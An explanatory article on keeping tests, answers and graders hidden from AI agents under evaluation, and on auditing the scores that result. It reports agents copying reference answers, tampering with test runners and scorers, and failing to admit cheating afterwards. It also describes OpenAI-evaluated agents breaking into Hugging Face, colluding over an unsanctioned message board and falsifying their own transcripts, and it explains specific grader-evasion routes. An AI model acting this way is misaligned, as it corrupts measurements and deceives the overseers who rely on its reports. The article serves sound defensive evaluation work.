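# Keeping graders and answers hidden from the AI agent under evaluation, and auditing the result

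## What an evaluator hides from the agent, and what an auditor needs to see

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a browser and acting on the results. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The scores influence which models people study, fund and deploy. A score is meaningful only if the agent got it by doing the tasks, so evaluators hide certain things from the agent, above all the answers. But an auditor needs to see those same things to check the benchmark. Giving the auditor access while keeping the agent out is a problem of computer security as much as test design.

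### One coding task, from instructions to verdict

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) takes its running example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering jobs in software repositories. The agent must extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that a slice can take a step, as in Python. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` should give `"ace"`, every second letter, and a step of −1 should reverse an array.

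The person or team running the evaluation (the operator) starts the harness, which is the software that manages everything else. The harness creates a container (an isolated software environment) with a copy of the ABS repository, gives the agent its instructions and tools, and records what happens. In this container, called the agent environment, the agent reads and edits the source code of the ABS interpreter and tries out expressions of its own. These trial runs don't count towards the result.

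When the agent stops, the harness collects the agent's changes and applies them to a clean copy of the repository in a separate container, the evaluation environment. The grader then decides whether the attempt passes. Here the grader is a program, though for other tasks it may be another model or a person. It runs the modified interpreter on the test expressions and compares each result with the expected one. The operator receives the verdict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls each attempt a trial and its complete record, including tool calls and reasoning, a transcript.

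An auditor usually comes in afterward to check that the benchmark is sound and that the agent earned its reported score. The auditor can be anyone other than the agent, including a colleague of the operator or an outsider.

### The protected material

An agent that read the expected answer `"ace"` in the ABS tests could hard-code the interpreter to return that string without implementing the feature. Expected answers are the most obvious thing to hide, but seeing other material also helps an agent.

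| Material | What it is | What an agent gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | The values that the output has to match | It can reproduce the values without doing the task |
| Hidden test inputs | The cases on which the grader will run the work | It can handle those cases and ignore all others |
| Reference solution | The task author's own working answer | It can copy the whole solution |
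| Grading code | The program that runs the checks and decides | It learns which checks are loose and what the grader takes on trust |
| Rubric or judge prompt | The written criteria for a grader that is itself a model | It can write to the criteria, or aim text at the judge |
| Random seed | The number from which a program generates "random" test inputs | It can work out the inputs in advance |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys for the grader or its data stores | It can open the other secrets, or reach services that several runs share |

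Several of these gains have already occurred in practice. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model retrieved an answer that the scoring program had already calculated. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the reference solutions (the official fixes) from the repository's history. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used a package mirror's shared login credentials to build a message board, where they passed notes between runs.

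The agent should be told the task's requirements, so they do not belong in the table. Anthropic gives the example of a Terminal-Bench task that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. An agent could fail that task through no fault of its own. Everything the grader checks should follow from the instructions, even though the specific test cases and their answers stay hidden.

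### Hidden from whom

Each secret must be kept from the agent during the run, and also from any code the agent leaves behind. Grading often involves running that code, so the agent can still act inside the evaluation environment after it has stopped working.

An evaluator may also need to hide test data from the developer who trains the model, who can otherwise tune the system to it, perhaps without intending to. *TIRA Integrated Research Architecture* (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform for research competitions and distinguishes degrees of blindness. In a blind evaluation, the developer sees only training data. In a half-blind one, the developer also sees the test inputs, but not the answers. In a pseudo-blind one, the experimenter has both the test inputs and the answers and promises to ignore them. According to the paper, the vast majority of experiments in empirical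 computer science are pseudo-blind.

Hiding test data from developers makes their work harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a programme on detecting hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, in which research teams submitted packaged detectors to run on non-public data at NIST, the US standards institute. Research code often relies on its author's supervision, but the teams were not there to supervise these runs, so their software had to be much more stable. A take-home test set would have allowed closer supervision, but it would also have let people inspect the data themselves, and the programme wanted to test automated tools.

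The third audience is the public. Publishing a secret also reveals it to the other two audiences, since developers train on public text and many agents can search the web. But an agent that finds an answer file in one run does not reveal it to anyone else unless something the agent wrote survives the run.

Evaluators have to distinguish what an agent can access during a run from answers the model memorised in training. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical benchmark, BrokenBench, made in 2024 from open-source programs with known security flaws. By 2026 the maintainers have fixed most of the flaws and write-ups are online. A model trained that year scores considerably higher because it remembers the published fixes, and it could do this even inside a perfectly sealed container. Isolation and access logs address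 what the agent can reach during a run, but the main remedy for memorisation is new or unpublished test material. When Houlamy and colleagues had an AI attacker try to pass tasks without solving them, 12 of its 64 successes relied only on public answers that it had recalled or looked up.

### What can be public

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak and are hard to replace, while a key is small and easy to change. Cryptographers have followed Kerckhoffs's principle ever since, and it also applies well to grading. The harness and grading code correspond to the cipher's design, and the expected answers and random seed correspond to the key. If the grading code contains no answers and draws its random inputs from a secret seed, an agent can read all of it and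 still not know what output will pass.

One weakness of the analogy is that an operator can pick a new seed for every run with no effort, but has to write new tests to replace expected answers that have been exposed.

Publishing the grading code also helps an attacker somewhat. Houlamy and colleagues ran their attacker on 180 tasks under SplitBench, a framework that keeps expected answers out of every environment the agent's code can control. An attacker that knew only the framework's general design passed 22 of 139 completed attempts (16%) without solving the task. With the grading code, it passed 42 of 168 (25%). The comparison is rough because the attacking model's own safeguards stopped more attempts in the first condition. Most of the extra passes exploited tests that were already too loose. Hiding the code would have made those tests harder to exploit, but also harder for an outsider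 to notice and repair. One pass came from a comment in the grading code that stated the expected answer, so someone needs to check the code for answers before it is published.

Programming contests faced these problems long before AI agents did. A contest judge compiles a contestant's program, runs it on prepared inputs and checks the outputs, and some contestants cheat. In *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006), Forišek listed the correct outputs and the problem author's solution among the things an attacker would look for. He advised making the system's design public and, ideally, keeping most of the restricted material off the machine that runs submissions. The rules of the 2010 International Olympiad in Informatics gave contestants a prototype grader with the same interface as the official one but different test examples. Still, Mareš (2021) writes in *Security of Grading Systems*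 that secret inputs or even correct outputs turned up "surprisingly often" in files that a submitted program could read, usually because somebody had misconfigured the system. TIRA, in use since 2012, hides test sets more strictly in research competitions. It copies the virtual machine that holds a participant's software, disconnects the copy from the internet, attaches the test data, and afterwards deletes or resets the machine so that no trace of the data remains.

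### Restraint and architecture

An evaluator could also leave the answers within reach and rely on the agent not to look. Abdelnabi and colleagues call this an inner protection, meaning a constraint on the agent's behaviour that comes from its training. Outer protections are constraints built into the evaluation's architecture, such as hardware-enforced isolation or separate access rights for the agent and the answers. They argue that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, and that this is a mistake for security benchmarks in particular. An agent being tested on breaking into systems may find the benchmark easier to break into than the target.

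Past evaluations support them, and not only for security tasks. Wang and colleagues cite METR's observation that two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gamed their scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs without being prompted to. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for material related to their tasks. Newer models may well behave better on average, but an evaluator who relies on their restraint needs it to hold in every run that counts toward the result.

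Outer protections can fail too. In BrokenBench, the answers sit on the host machine, outside the agent's container. The imagined agent discovers that its container can reach the host's management interface, uses that to read the answers, and reports every flaw correctly without analysing any of the programs. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that operators must keep monitoring these protections and testing them against the agents they are supposed to contain.

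### What an auditor has to establish

Anyone who wants to rely on a reported score needs to know that the tests are correct, that the grader applied them, and that the agent did not access protected material.

Tests can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. In Terminal-Bench's `count-dataset-tokens` task, the agent must count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file, but the test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the file. One attacking agent passed with a file that contained every number below ten million. Houlamy and colleagues found tests that accept unsolved work in at least 34 of their 180 tasks. Tests that reject correct answers understate a model's ability. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where, among other faults, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the bugs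 and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. To find such faults, an auditor has to read the tests alongside the instructions and expected answers, and run the reference solution to confirm that it passes.

Good tests are of little use if the grader misreports their results. On one DeepSWE task, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes in five attempts. In SWE-bench, a submitted patch could change the reported outcome of every test because the grader relied on reports from a container that the patch could influence. To recompute the verdict, an auditor needs the grading code and the agent's finished work, and preferably the raw outputs.

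The auditor's hardest task is showing that the agent did not reach protected material, because that means proving a negative. Anthropic noticed in some internal evaluations that Claude was gaining an unfair advantage by reading the git history left over from earlier trials. A leftover like that creates an exposure, meaning that the agent could reach protected material, whether or not it did. The auditor therefore has to examine what was in the agent's environment as well as what the agent did there, and know the protected material well enough to recognise a copied answer. The transcript helps, but Houlamy and colleagues treat it as untrusted data, since the agent writes much of it and could mislead whoever reads it.

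These checks are easiest when all the files are in one place. Suppose the operator of the ABS task put the tests, the expected values, the official fix, the grader and the logs into the container where the agent works, and saved that container at the end. An auditor could open it, compare the tests with the instructions, run the official fix, grade the agent's work again and search the logs. The auditor would not have to ask the operator for anything or wonder whether the files came from the same version of the benchmark.

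But the agent had a command line in that container for the whole run. It could have opened any file it had permission to read long before the auditor did, and edited any log it had permission to write. Wang and colleagues list a shared environment and answers shipped with the test among the recurring flaws of agent benchmarks. Their automated auditor exploited flaws of these and other kinds to reach near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. Whoever audits the run doesn't need to read the answers where the agent works, or while it is working.

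## Why showing the agent protected material to simplify auditing spoils the measurement

A benchmark builder may still want the tests, expected answers and grader in the agent's container, for fairly good reasons.

### The case for one container

If the grader runs in a different container from the agent, with a slightly different version of some library, a correct solution may fail there, and the auditor has to work out whether the agent or the setup was at fault. Running the grader in the agent's container avoids this problem.

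It also leaves a single record of the instructions, every command, the tests and the verdict, which auditors can use to settle disputes. *BenchShield* (2026) covers 456 agent runs that annotators checked for reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Some agents had tried tricks that earned no credit from the grader. Annotators could judge those attempts only because they still had the reward records and the grader's output.

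Reproduction gets easier too, as an outsider can download one container image and rerun everything.

The best argument for leaving the answers within the agent's reach is that an access log seems to let the auditor show that the agent never saw them. Software in the workspace can record each file that the agent's code opens, as in Atinafu and Cohen's *RewardHackingAgents* (2026). If the answer file never appears in the log, the auditor has evidence that the agent earned its score. If it does appear, the auditor knows which runs to examine. On this view, hiding the answers loses information, because nobody learns which agents would have looked.

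Restricting the agent's access also has drawbacks. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for benchmark builders, argues that limits on an agent's permissions can make a task hard in uninteresting ways, and recommends unrestricted access. Every agent also gets the same container, so comparisons between agents would seem fair even without restrictions.

However, the guide advises keeping the reference answer out of the environment, because nothing would stop an agent from copying it, and making a benchmark resistant to gaming even if the models tested on it follow the rules. An operator can let the agent act freely in its container and still decide what the container holds.

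### What a pass is worth

Suppose two agents, A and B, attempt the same 100 tasks with the answers in the container. Agent A solves 50 tasks and never looks at an answer. Agent B solves 40 and copies the answer in a quarter of the 60 tasks it can't solve. The copying adds 15 passes, so B scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55% and ranks above A, even though A solved more tasks.

More generally, if an agent solves a share *s* of the tasks and copies the answer in a share *c* of the rest, its pass rate is

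*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

The operator observes only *p*. A pass rate of 55% could come from an agent that solves 55% and never copies, from agent B, or from an agent that solves 10% and copies in half of its failures. When the agent cannot reach the answers, *c* is zero and *p* equals *s*, at least if the tests are sound.

Giving every agent the same container doesn't make this fair, because *c* is a property of the agent, not the container. Agent B overtakes A once B copies in more than a sixth of its failures. At the same copying rate, a weak agent gains more than a strong one because it has more failures to turn into passes. If all agents copied whenever they got stuck, they would all score 100%.

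Individual passes also become less reliable. Of B's 55 passes, 40 are genuine, but the output doesn't show which ones. An auditor who picks a pass at random has a 73% chance of picking a task B solved.

Real agents differ in how much they cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold, while one model didn't cheat at all, so no single correction factor could have corrected the scores. The cheating included searching the web for published solutions as well as reading answer files in the evaluation infrastructure, so the gap between the two pass rates isn't due only to material exposed inside a container.

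In *BenchShield*, 314 of the 456 runs (69%) contained reward hacking. Most often, this was possible because the agent could overwrite files the grader relied on. Exposed reference or protected material also commonly made it possible. An operator who puts everything in one container and gives the agent full permissions creates both conditions.

### Telling the agent not to look

Adding an instruction not to cheat to the prompt makes cheating in a single container less likely, but does not rule it out. Kouremetis found that the models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the harshest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one.

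*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a much smaller effect. A prompt about producing valid results lowered the rate of reward hacking by about 6 percentage points, from a starting rate above 50%. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate rose by 8 points.

The uneven response matters more for a ranking than the average response does. Suppose the instruction stops one agent from copying altogether but only halves another's copying. The gap between their scores then depends partly on how well each follows the instruction. That difference may be worth knowing, but it doesn't belong in a table of coding or mathematics scores, where readers couldn't separate it from the rest of the score.

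### Reads that may be innocent

In the ABS task, the agent has to add a step to slices. Suppose the test file with the expected value `"ace"` sits in the repository. One agent begins, as a sensible engineer would, by searching the whole repository for the word "slice", which opens every file, including the test file. Another agent opens only the test file, studies the expected values and writes an interpreter that returns exactly those. The access log was meant to distinguish these cases, but it records a read of protected material for both agents.

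Counting how often the agent reads the protected file makes the measurement worse. An agent that explores carefully may open the file a dozen times through searches and test runs without paying attention to its contents, while one looking for the answer needs to open it only once. The count therefore partly measures thoroughness, which is a good quality in a programmer.

To make the log useful again, an auditor has to decide whether the file's content affected the work, which the log doesn't record. The transcript sometimes shows this, but Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports discouraging results from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated. When asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half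 the time. Some had written hardly any reasoning at the step the institute flagged, so even a transcript that contains every command may not show why the model ran them.

Exposure also harms agents that behave well. Suppose an agent sees `"ace"` in its search results and intends to ignore it. The value still reveals that the slice starts with the first letter, not the second. If the agent then implements the feature correctly, neither the auditor nor the agent can tell how much seeing the value helped, so an honest agent can't show that it solved the task on its own.

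When the answers are stored where the agent can't access them, a failed attempt to open them leaves the score sound, because the agent saw no protected content. This holds even if the auditor never finds out whether the agent was curious, searching clumsily or trying to cheat.

### Throwing out the runs that looked

Another fix is to keep the answers in the container, rely on the log to identify the runs in which the agent read them, and handle those runs separately. Even if the log is perfect and the agent copied the answers every time it read them, the operator still has to decide what to do with agent B's 15 copied passes.

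| Treatment of runs that read the answer | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 50 of 100 (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Discard them | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 85 (47%) |
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Discarding the copied runs puts A back on top but still overstates B's score by seven points. All 15 discarded runs were on tasks that B couldn't solve, so the remaining tasks are an easier set than the one A faced. The bias grows as B copies more. If B had copied on all 60 tasks it couldn't solve, only its 40 real successes would remain, and it would score 100%.

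Counting the runs as failures gives the correct figure of 40% only because the example assumes that B never reads an answer to a task it could have solved. If B also opens the answer file in 10 of the 40 tasks it can solve, counting all 25 runs as failures gives 30%, which is too low. Discarding them gives 30 of 75, or 40%, which is correct because B now looks equally often whether or not it can solve the task. Each treatment is correct under a different assumption about when agents look, and the operator can't check the assumption without knowing how the agent would have done without the answers, which is what the benchmark was meant to measure.

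METR (2026) encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

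| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. The designers of these tasks had tried to hide the answers, so an operator who deliberately exposes them should expect more disputed runs.

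### Secrets that outlast the run

The damage can also spread beyond one run. Once an agent opens the answer file, the answers are in the transcript, so anyone who publishes the complete trace for outsiders to check also publishes the answers. A developer who trains the next model on transcripts of earlier runs may train it on the answers, which later isolation cannot undo. Sharing the container image to make the run easy to reproduce releases the whole answer set at once. The complete trace and shareable image make the single container attractive to auditors, but they also shorten the benchmark's useful life.

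Secrets can also pass directly between runs if the runs share a writable service. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of reading the answers and leaving a note for later runs. After 200 independent runs, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An operator who considers only the risk from each individual run will underestimate the chance of a leak across all of them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shared what they learned. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments so that the others could learn from the result. METR judges that together they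 reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

### Agents that study the scorer

Earlier agents also took an interest in how evaluators scored them. A NIST post quotes METR's observation from January 2025 that models were changing tests or scoring code, or getting hold of an answer "that's used to check their work". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes cataloguing such cases by monitoring the models' written reasoning, and concludes that the models knew the behaviour went against what users wanted and did it anyway.

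The rates from that period are hard to compare. According to *EvilGenie* (2025), METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5, or 2.3%. The figure for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more than 30%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against reading a trend into the difference. METR's cases involved visible tests, stored answers and manipulated timers, and how often they occur depends on the task and on the software around the model. The survey recommends that anyone who reports such a rate also state whether the agent could inspect the tests or the scoring code.

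In the 2026 incident, the agents targeted the scorer even when they already had the answers. Many of those who started looking for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. METR reports that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a general way to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. They held back from submitting these answers because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any obtained improperly. Most of the activity on the board then went into finding ways to fool or tamper with the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and METR thinks the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, more than to steal answer keys. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents were worried about.

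This incident seems to support showing agents the scorer's general design, which fits Kerckhoffs's advice to publish the design and hide the key. If the agents had been able to read the scorer, they would have had less reason to break into Hugging Face's systems to learn about it. But they were trying to pass tasks that had no legitimate solution, and with the scorer and answers in their own containers, they could have done so quietly. Hugging Face would have been better off, but OpenAI's benchmark score would have included false passes.

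The incident also weakens the argument from the complete trace, because a log is weaker evidence the more access the agent has to it. The agents extensively researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found that they had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

### An experiment with an open evaluator

In all these cases the agents did something that the people evaluating them objected to. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what exposure does when agents are allowed to read the evaluator. The setting is program evolution, in which a language model writes many versions of a program, an evaluator scores each one, and the system builds on the best. The paper compares its own system, EvoTrias, which normally keeps the evaluator's source code private, with CORAL, an existing system whose coding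 agents may read that code. CORAL was tested with one agent (CORAL-1) and with four (CORAL-4).

In the signal-processing task, a program had to clean up a noisy signal. The evaluator ran it on five fixed signals and combined several measures, including smoothness, tracking error and noise reduction, into one score. In the exposed setting, the prompts pointed the agents to the evaluator's source, which they could read, including the fixed test signals. In the protected setting, the prompt forbade reading the source and the software blocked attempts to do so. Each system ran three times in each setting.

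Ai and colleagues then scored every final program on three sets of signals: the original five, 25 new signals from the same five families, and 20 shifted signals with new families, different kinds of noise and a wider range of lengths. The numbers are averages over the three runs.

| System | Evaluator | Original signals | New signals, same families | Shifted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL-1 | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
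| CORAL-1 | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL-4 | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL-4 | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

Exposure raised scores by an average of 0.093 on the original signals, about 0.052 on new signals from the same families, and only 0.009 on the shifted signals. So most of the apparent improvement was a better fit to the five original signals, or to signals very much like them.

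For someone reading a leaderboard, the difference between the original and the shifted score may matter more. In the protected setting, the original score was within 0.025 of the shifted score for every system, and slightly too low for two of the three. In the exposed setting, it was too high by 0.078 to 0.089. On the original signals, CORAL-4 clearly beat CORAL-1 when the evaluator was protected, but CORAL-1 led by 0.004 when it was exposed, although CORAL-4 still did better on both sets of new signals. This is a mild version of what happened to agents A and B, and no system had to break a rule to produce it.

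The average combines a loss of 0.020 each for CORAL-4 and EvoTrias with a gain of 0.066 for CORAL-1 on the shifted signals when the systems could read the evaluator. CORAL-1 was also the weakest system in the protected setting, so it may have had the most to learn about the task from the evaluator. The gain could also be luck. In a separate comparison on the same task, CORAL-1's original score had a standard deviation of 0.059 across three runs, which makes a difference of 0.066 between two three-run averages hard to interpret. The pattern on the original signals is more convincing, because all three systems moved in the same direction by at least 0.070, but it still comes from only one task.

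### The scoring rule and the test cases

An evaluator's source code contains the scoring rule and the test cases. In this experiment, the rule sets how much weight smoothness gets against, say, tracking error, and the test cases are five signals. An engineer who knows the rule can build a filter that makes the right trade-offs on any signal, while one who knows the signals can build a filter that works on those five but may not work on others.

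One of the exposed CORAL-1 programs did the latter. It sorted each incoming signal into one of a few types, using thresholds that recovered the evaluator's five families, and sent each type to a separately tuned procedure. According to a comment in the code, the settings had been tuned against the grader's fixed seeds. The program scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the shifted ones. A protected EvoTrias program estimated the noise level from whatever signal it received and treated all signals alike. It scored 0.719 on the original signals and 0.730 on the shifted ones. Ai and colleagues picked these two programs as illustrations, and the programs come from different systems, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of exposure.

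In the protected setting, the agents still received a public description of the objective, the constraints and what the metrics mean. This division between public and protected material is right for most tests of skill, including the ABS task.

The division isn't exact, because an agent can also exploit a scoring rule. The same CORAL-1 program adjusted its final output point so that one penalty in the score dropped to zero, which doesn't make the signal any cleaner. All three sets of signals used the same scoring code, so any gain from this trick would carry over from the five original signals to the held-out results and look like real improvement there. Some of the 0.066 that CORAL-1 kept may have come from such tricks. New test cases catch programs that have fitted the old cases, but an evaluator also needs a second measure of quality that the agent hasn't seen, to catch programs that have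 fitted the scoring rule.

There are also tasks whose test case isn't secret. In a circle-packing task, the systems had to arrange 26 circles in a unit square as well as possible, and exposing the evaluator changed the scores by less than 1%. That one arrangement is the whole task, so a program that fits the test case perfectly has done what the user wanted. The evaluator can check an arrangement without containing a good one. If the container had also held the best known arrangement, the agents could have copied it, and the argument about agents A and B would apply again.

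### Tests that expose answers on purpose

The strongest counterexample to everything above is benchmarks that produce useful results by putting answers where the agent can find them. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has environments in ten categories, most of which give an agent a hard assignment and a chance to cheat on it. In one, the agent has to work out a photograph's location from visual clues, but the image's metadata mentions a separate file that holds the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read or use that file, but not if it only notices the metadata.

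Exposing the file is valid in this case because CheatBench's result for this task is the share of attempts in which the agent went for the file, not a measure of how well it can locate photographs. When an agent copies the coordinates, Phan and colleagues observe the behavior they set out to measure. In a test of skill, copying would spoil the measurement, because the evaluator wants to know what the agent can do without the file. CheatBench also counts unsuccessful attempts to cheat, which would make no sense in a score for ability.

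The design also helps separate innocent reads from deliberate ones, which is hard to do in an ordinary benchmark that keeps everything in one folder. The agent first finds only a clue, and must take a further, deliberate step to reach the answer. The assignment makes clear, in common-sense terms, that the user expects independent work. In a protein-design task, a leftover log revealed where a colleague had stored some submitted designs. After seven of its own designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 located the colleague's file, wrote that it shouldn't look at it, and opened it in the next command. That read is hard to call an accident, and it shows an agent turning to the answer after its own attempts had failed, which is the pattern that makes discarding runs misleading.

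*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to 89 command-line tasks, planting hidden solutions and readable tests so that software can detect any access to them. It builds on the approach that *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used for text-based games. Every flag corresponds to a real access, but an agent may also cheat without touching the planted material, so the reported rates are lower bounds.

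A low cheating rate on CheatBench is weak evidence that an operator can safely leave answers within an agent's reach, because the rate can change greatly with the task and the harness. Among the nine agents that Phan and colleagues compared, overall rates ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Yet Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated in the software category, opened the planted proof archive in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate over nine categories rose from 42% to 97% when it ran in a general-purpose harness instead of its developer's own. Phan and colleagues also caution that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities planted in the benchmark.

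To measure both an agent's skill and whether it cheats, an evaluator can run the tasks twice, once with the answers out of reach and once with an answer planted, and report the two results separately. Deliberate exposure also works well for testing a benchmark before release. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* suggests showing agents the signatures of the tests to see whether they do better than expected, and making a "please hack" version in which the prompt asks the agent to beat the grader. The builder reads the transcripts of those runs to find which tasks need repair, and leaves their passes out of any published score.

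## Separating the agent, the tests and the expected answers

The simplest way to keep the answers from an agent is to leave them out of its container until it has finished. For some tasks, this is nearly all an operator needs to do. In Terminal-Bench's `chess-best-move`, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. If the grader copies that file and compares the moves outside the container, no code the agent wrote runs where the answers are stored.

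In most coding tasks, however, the grader has to run code the agent wrote. To check whether the ABS interpreter turns `"abcdef"[::2]` into `"ace"`, for example, the grader has to run the interpreter, part of which the agent wrote. The agent's code therefore runs again just as the operator brings in the tests.

### What the agent's code can do during grading

The original ABS tests keep the inputs, expected values and comparisons in one file, which runs in the same environment as the modified interpreter. Even without seeing any answers while it worked, an agent acting in bad faith could add code to the interpreter that looks for the expected values or changes what the test program reports.

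Houlamy and colleagues collected known attacks and weaknesses of this kind. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent replaced a download utility in its container. When the test setup later used the utility, the replacement installed a test runner that always reported success. In another task, `polyglot-c-py`, the agent must write a single program that works as both Python and C. The tests run the Python side first and then the compiled C side in the same environment, so the Python side can replace the compiled program with one that prints the right answer. A submission can therefore pass even if its C side prints nothing.

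Hiding the answers, even perfectly, addresses only one of the six classes of attack they describe, in which the agent gets hold of the answers or other protected material. The other five are forging the test report, altering the tests or the tools they depend on, letting one test interfere with another, returning output that crashes or misleads the grader, and misusing network access.

### Where existing frameworks draw the boundary

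In METR's Task Standard, a 2024 format for evaluation tasks, the scoring code runs in the agent's container but under a different Unix user account, so file permissions can block the agent from the scorer's files. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tasks, also lets the agent's account be set for each task. This approach takes little effort to set up, but the answers are exposed if a single permission is wrong or the agent finds a way to gain administrator rights.

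Permissions also depend on which account runs a program, not on its purpose. If the scorer runs the agent's code under the scorer's account, that code can open everything the scorer can. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes the same problem in a research code whose compiler had to read files that the agent must not read. The container, the permission rules and the sandbox could not distinguish between the programs reading those files.

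Withholding the files is safer while the agent works. In Harbor's basic mode, the agent and the grader use the same environment one after the other. According to Harbor's *Reward Kit* documentation, Harbor copies the tests into the container and runs a script there. Harbor's *Overview* says the script writes the score to a file in the same environment. The agent's changes are still in place when the script runs, including any changes to the tools the script calls. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used this mode, which is why `polyglot-c-py` had the weakness described above.

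*CraftBench-UE* (Wu, Calderone and Tsen, 2026), a benchmark of 70 tasks for the game engine Unreal, discards the agent's environment before grading. Before the agent starts, the harness removes the reference solutions, the tests' source code and any repository data that could reveal them. It leaves empty stand-ins for the tests so that the project still compiles. After the agent finishes, the harness copies only the saved changes that the task allows into a fresh project, so replaced system tools and leftover background processes aren't carried over. It then restores the tests and runs them there.

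The CraftBench-UE harness also monitors the withheld locations and drops a run if it detects an exposure. Dropping runs can bias a score, as it did for agent B. But the published results contain a scored attempt for all 1,211 combinations of task, model and tool setup, so Wu and colleagues either dropped no runs or repeated the ones they dropped. The remaining weakness is that the submitted code and the restored tests run in the same engine session in the fresh project, so code written to fool the tests would run alongside them.

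Since May 2026, Harbor has let task authors choose to run grading in a separate container (Harbor, 2026). Harbor copies across only the files the author lists, and running processes do not carry over. The grading container can have different software and no internet access. However, it must hold the complete tests, according to the documentation of Prime Intellect, whose software also runs Harbor tasks. If the tests contain the expected answers, those answers are in the same container as the agent's code once grading begins.

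DeepSWE uses Harbor's separate container, but first applies the agent's changes there, so any file the agent added is present when the tests run. The SWE-bench harness also starts a fresh container and reads the verdict from the test log. According to a note in its code, a submission can print lines that look like passes. The harness catches them only if the test command also ends with an error. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the grader into a separate container and then hardened it over several rounds. The strongest attacker that could read the grader still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on their Terminal-Bench tasks.

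How much protection a separate container provides depends on what the agent submits. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on designing computer hardware and measures each design in a simulator. The agent has no direct access to the official simulator and submits designs through a program called the connector. The connector also controls which simulator source files the agent may read and removes details that would point to hidden reference designs. The agent therefore can't read the references, edit the official simulator, swap the workload or pass off a result from its own altered copy of the simulator as official.

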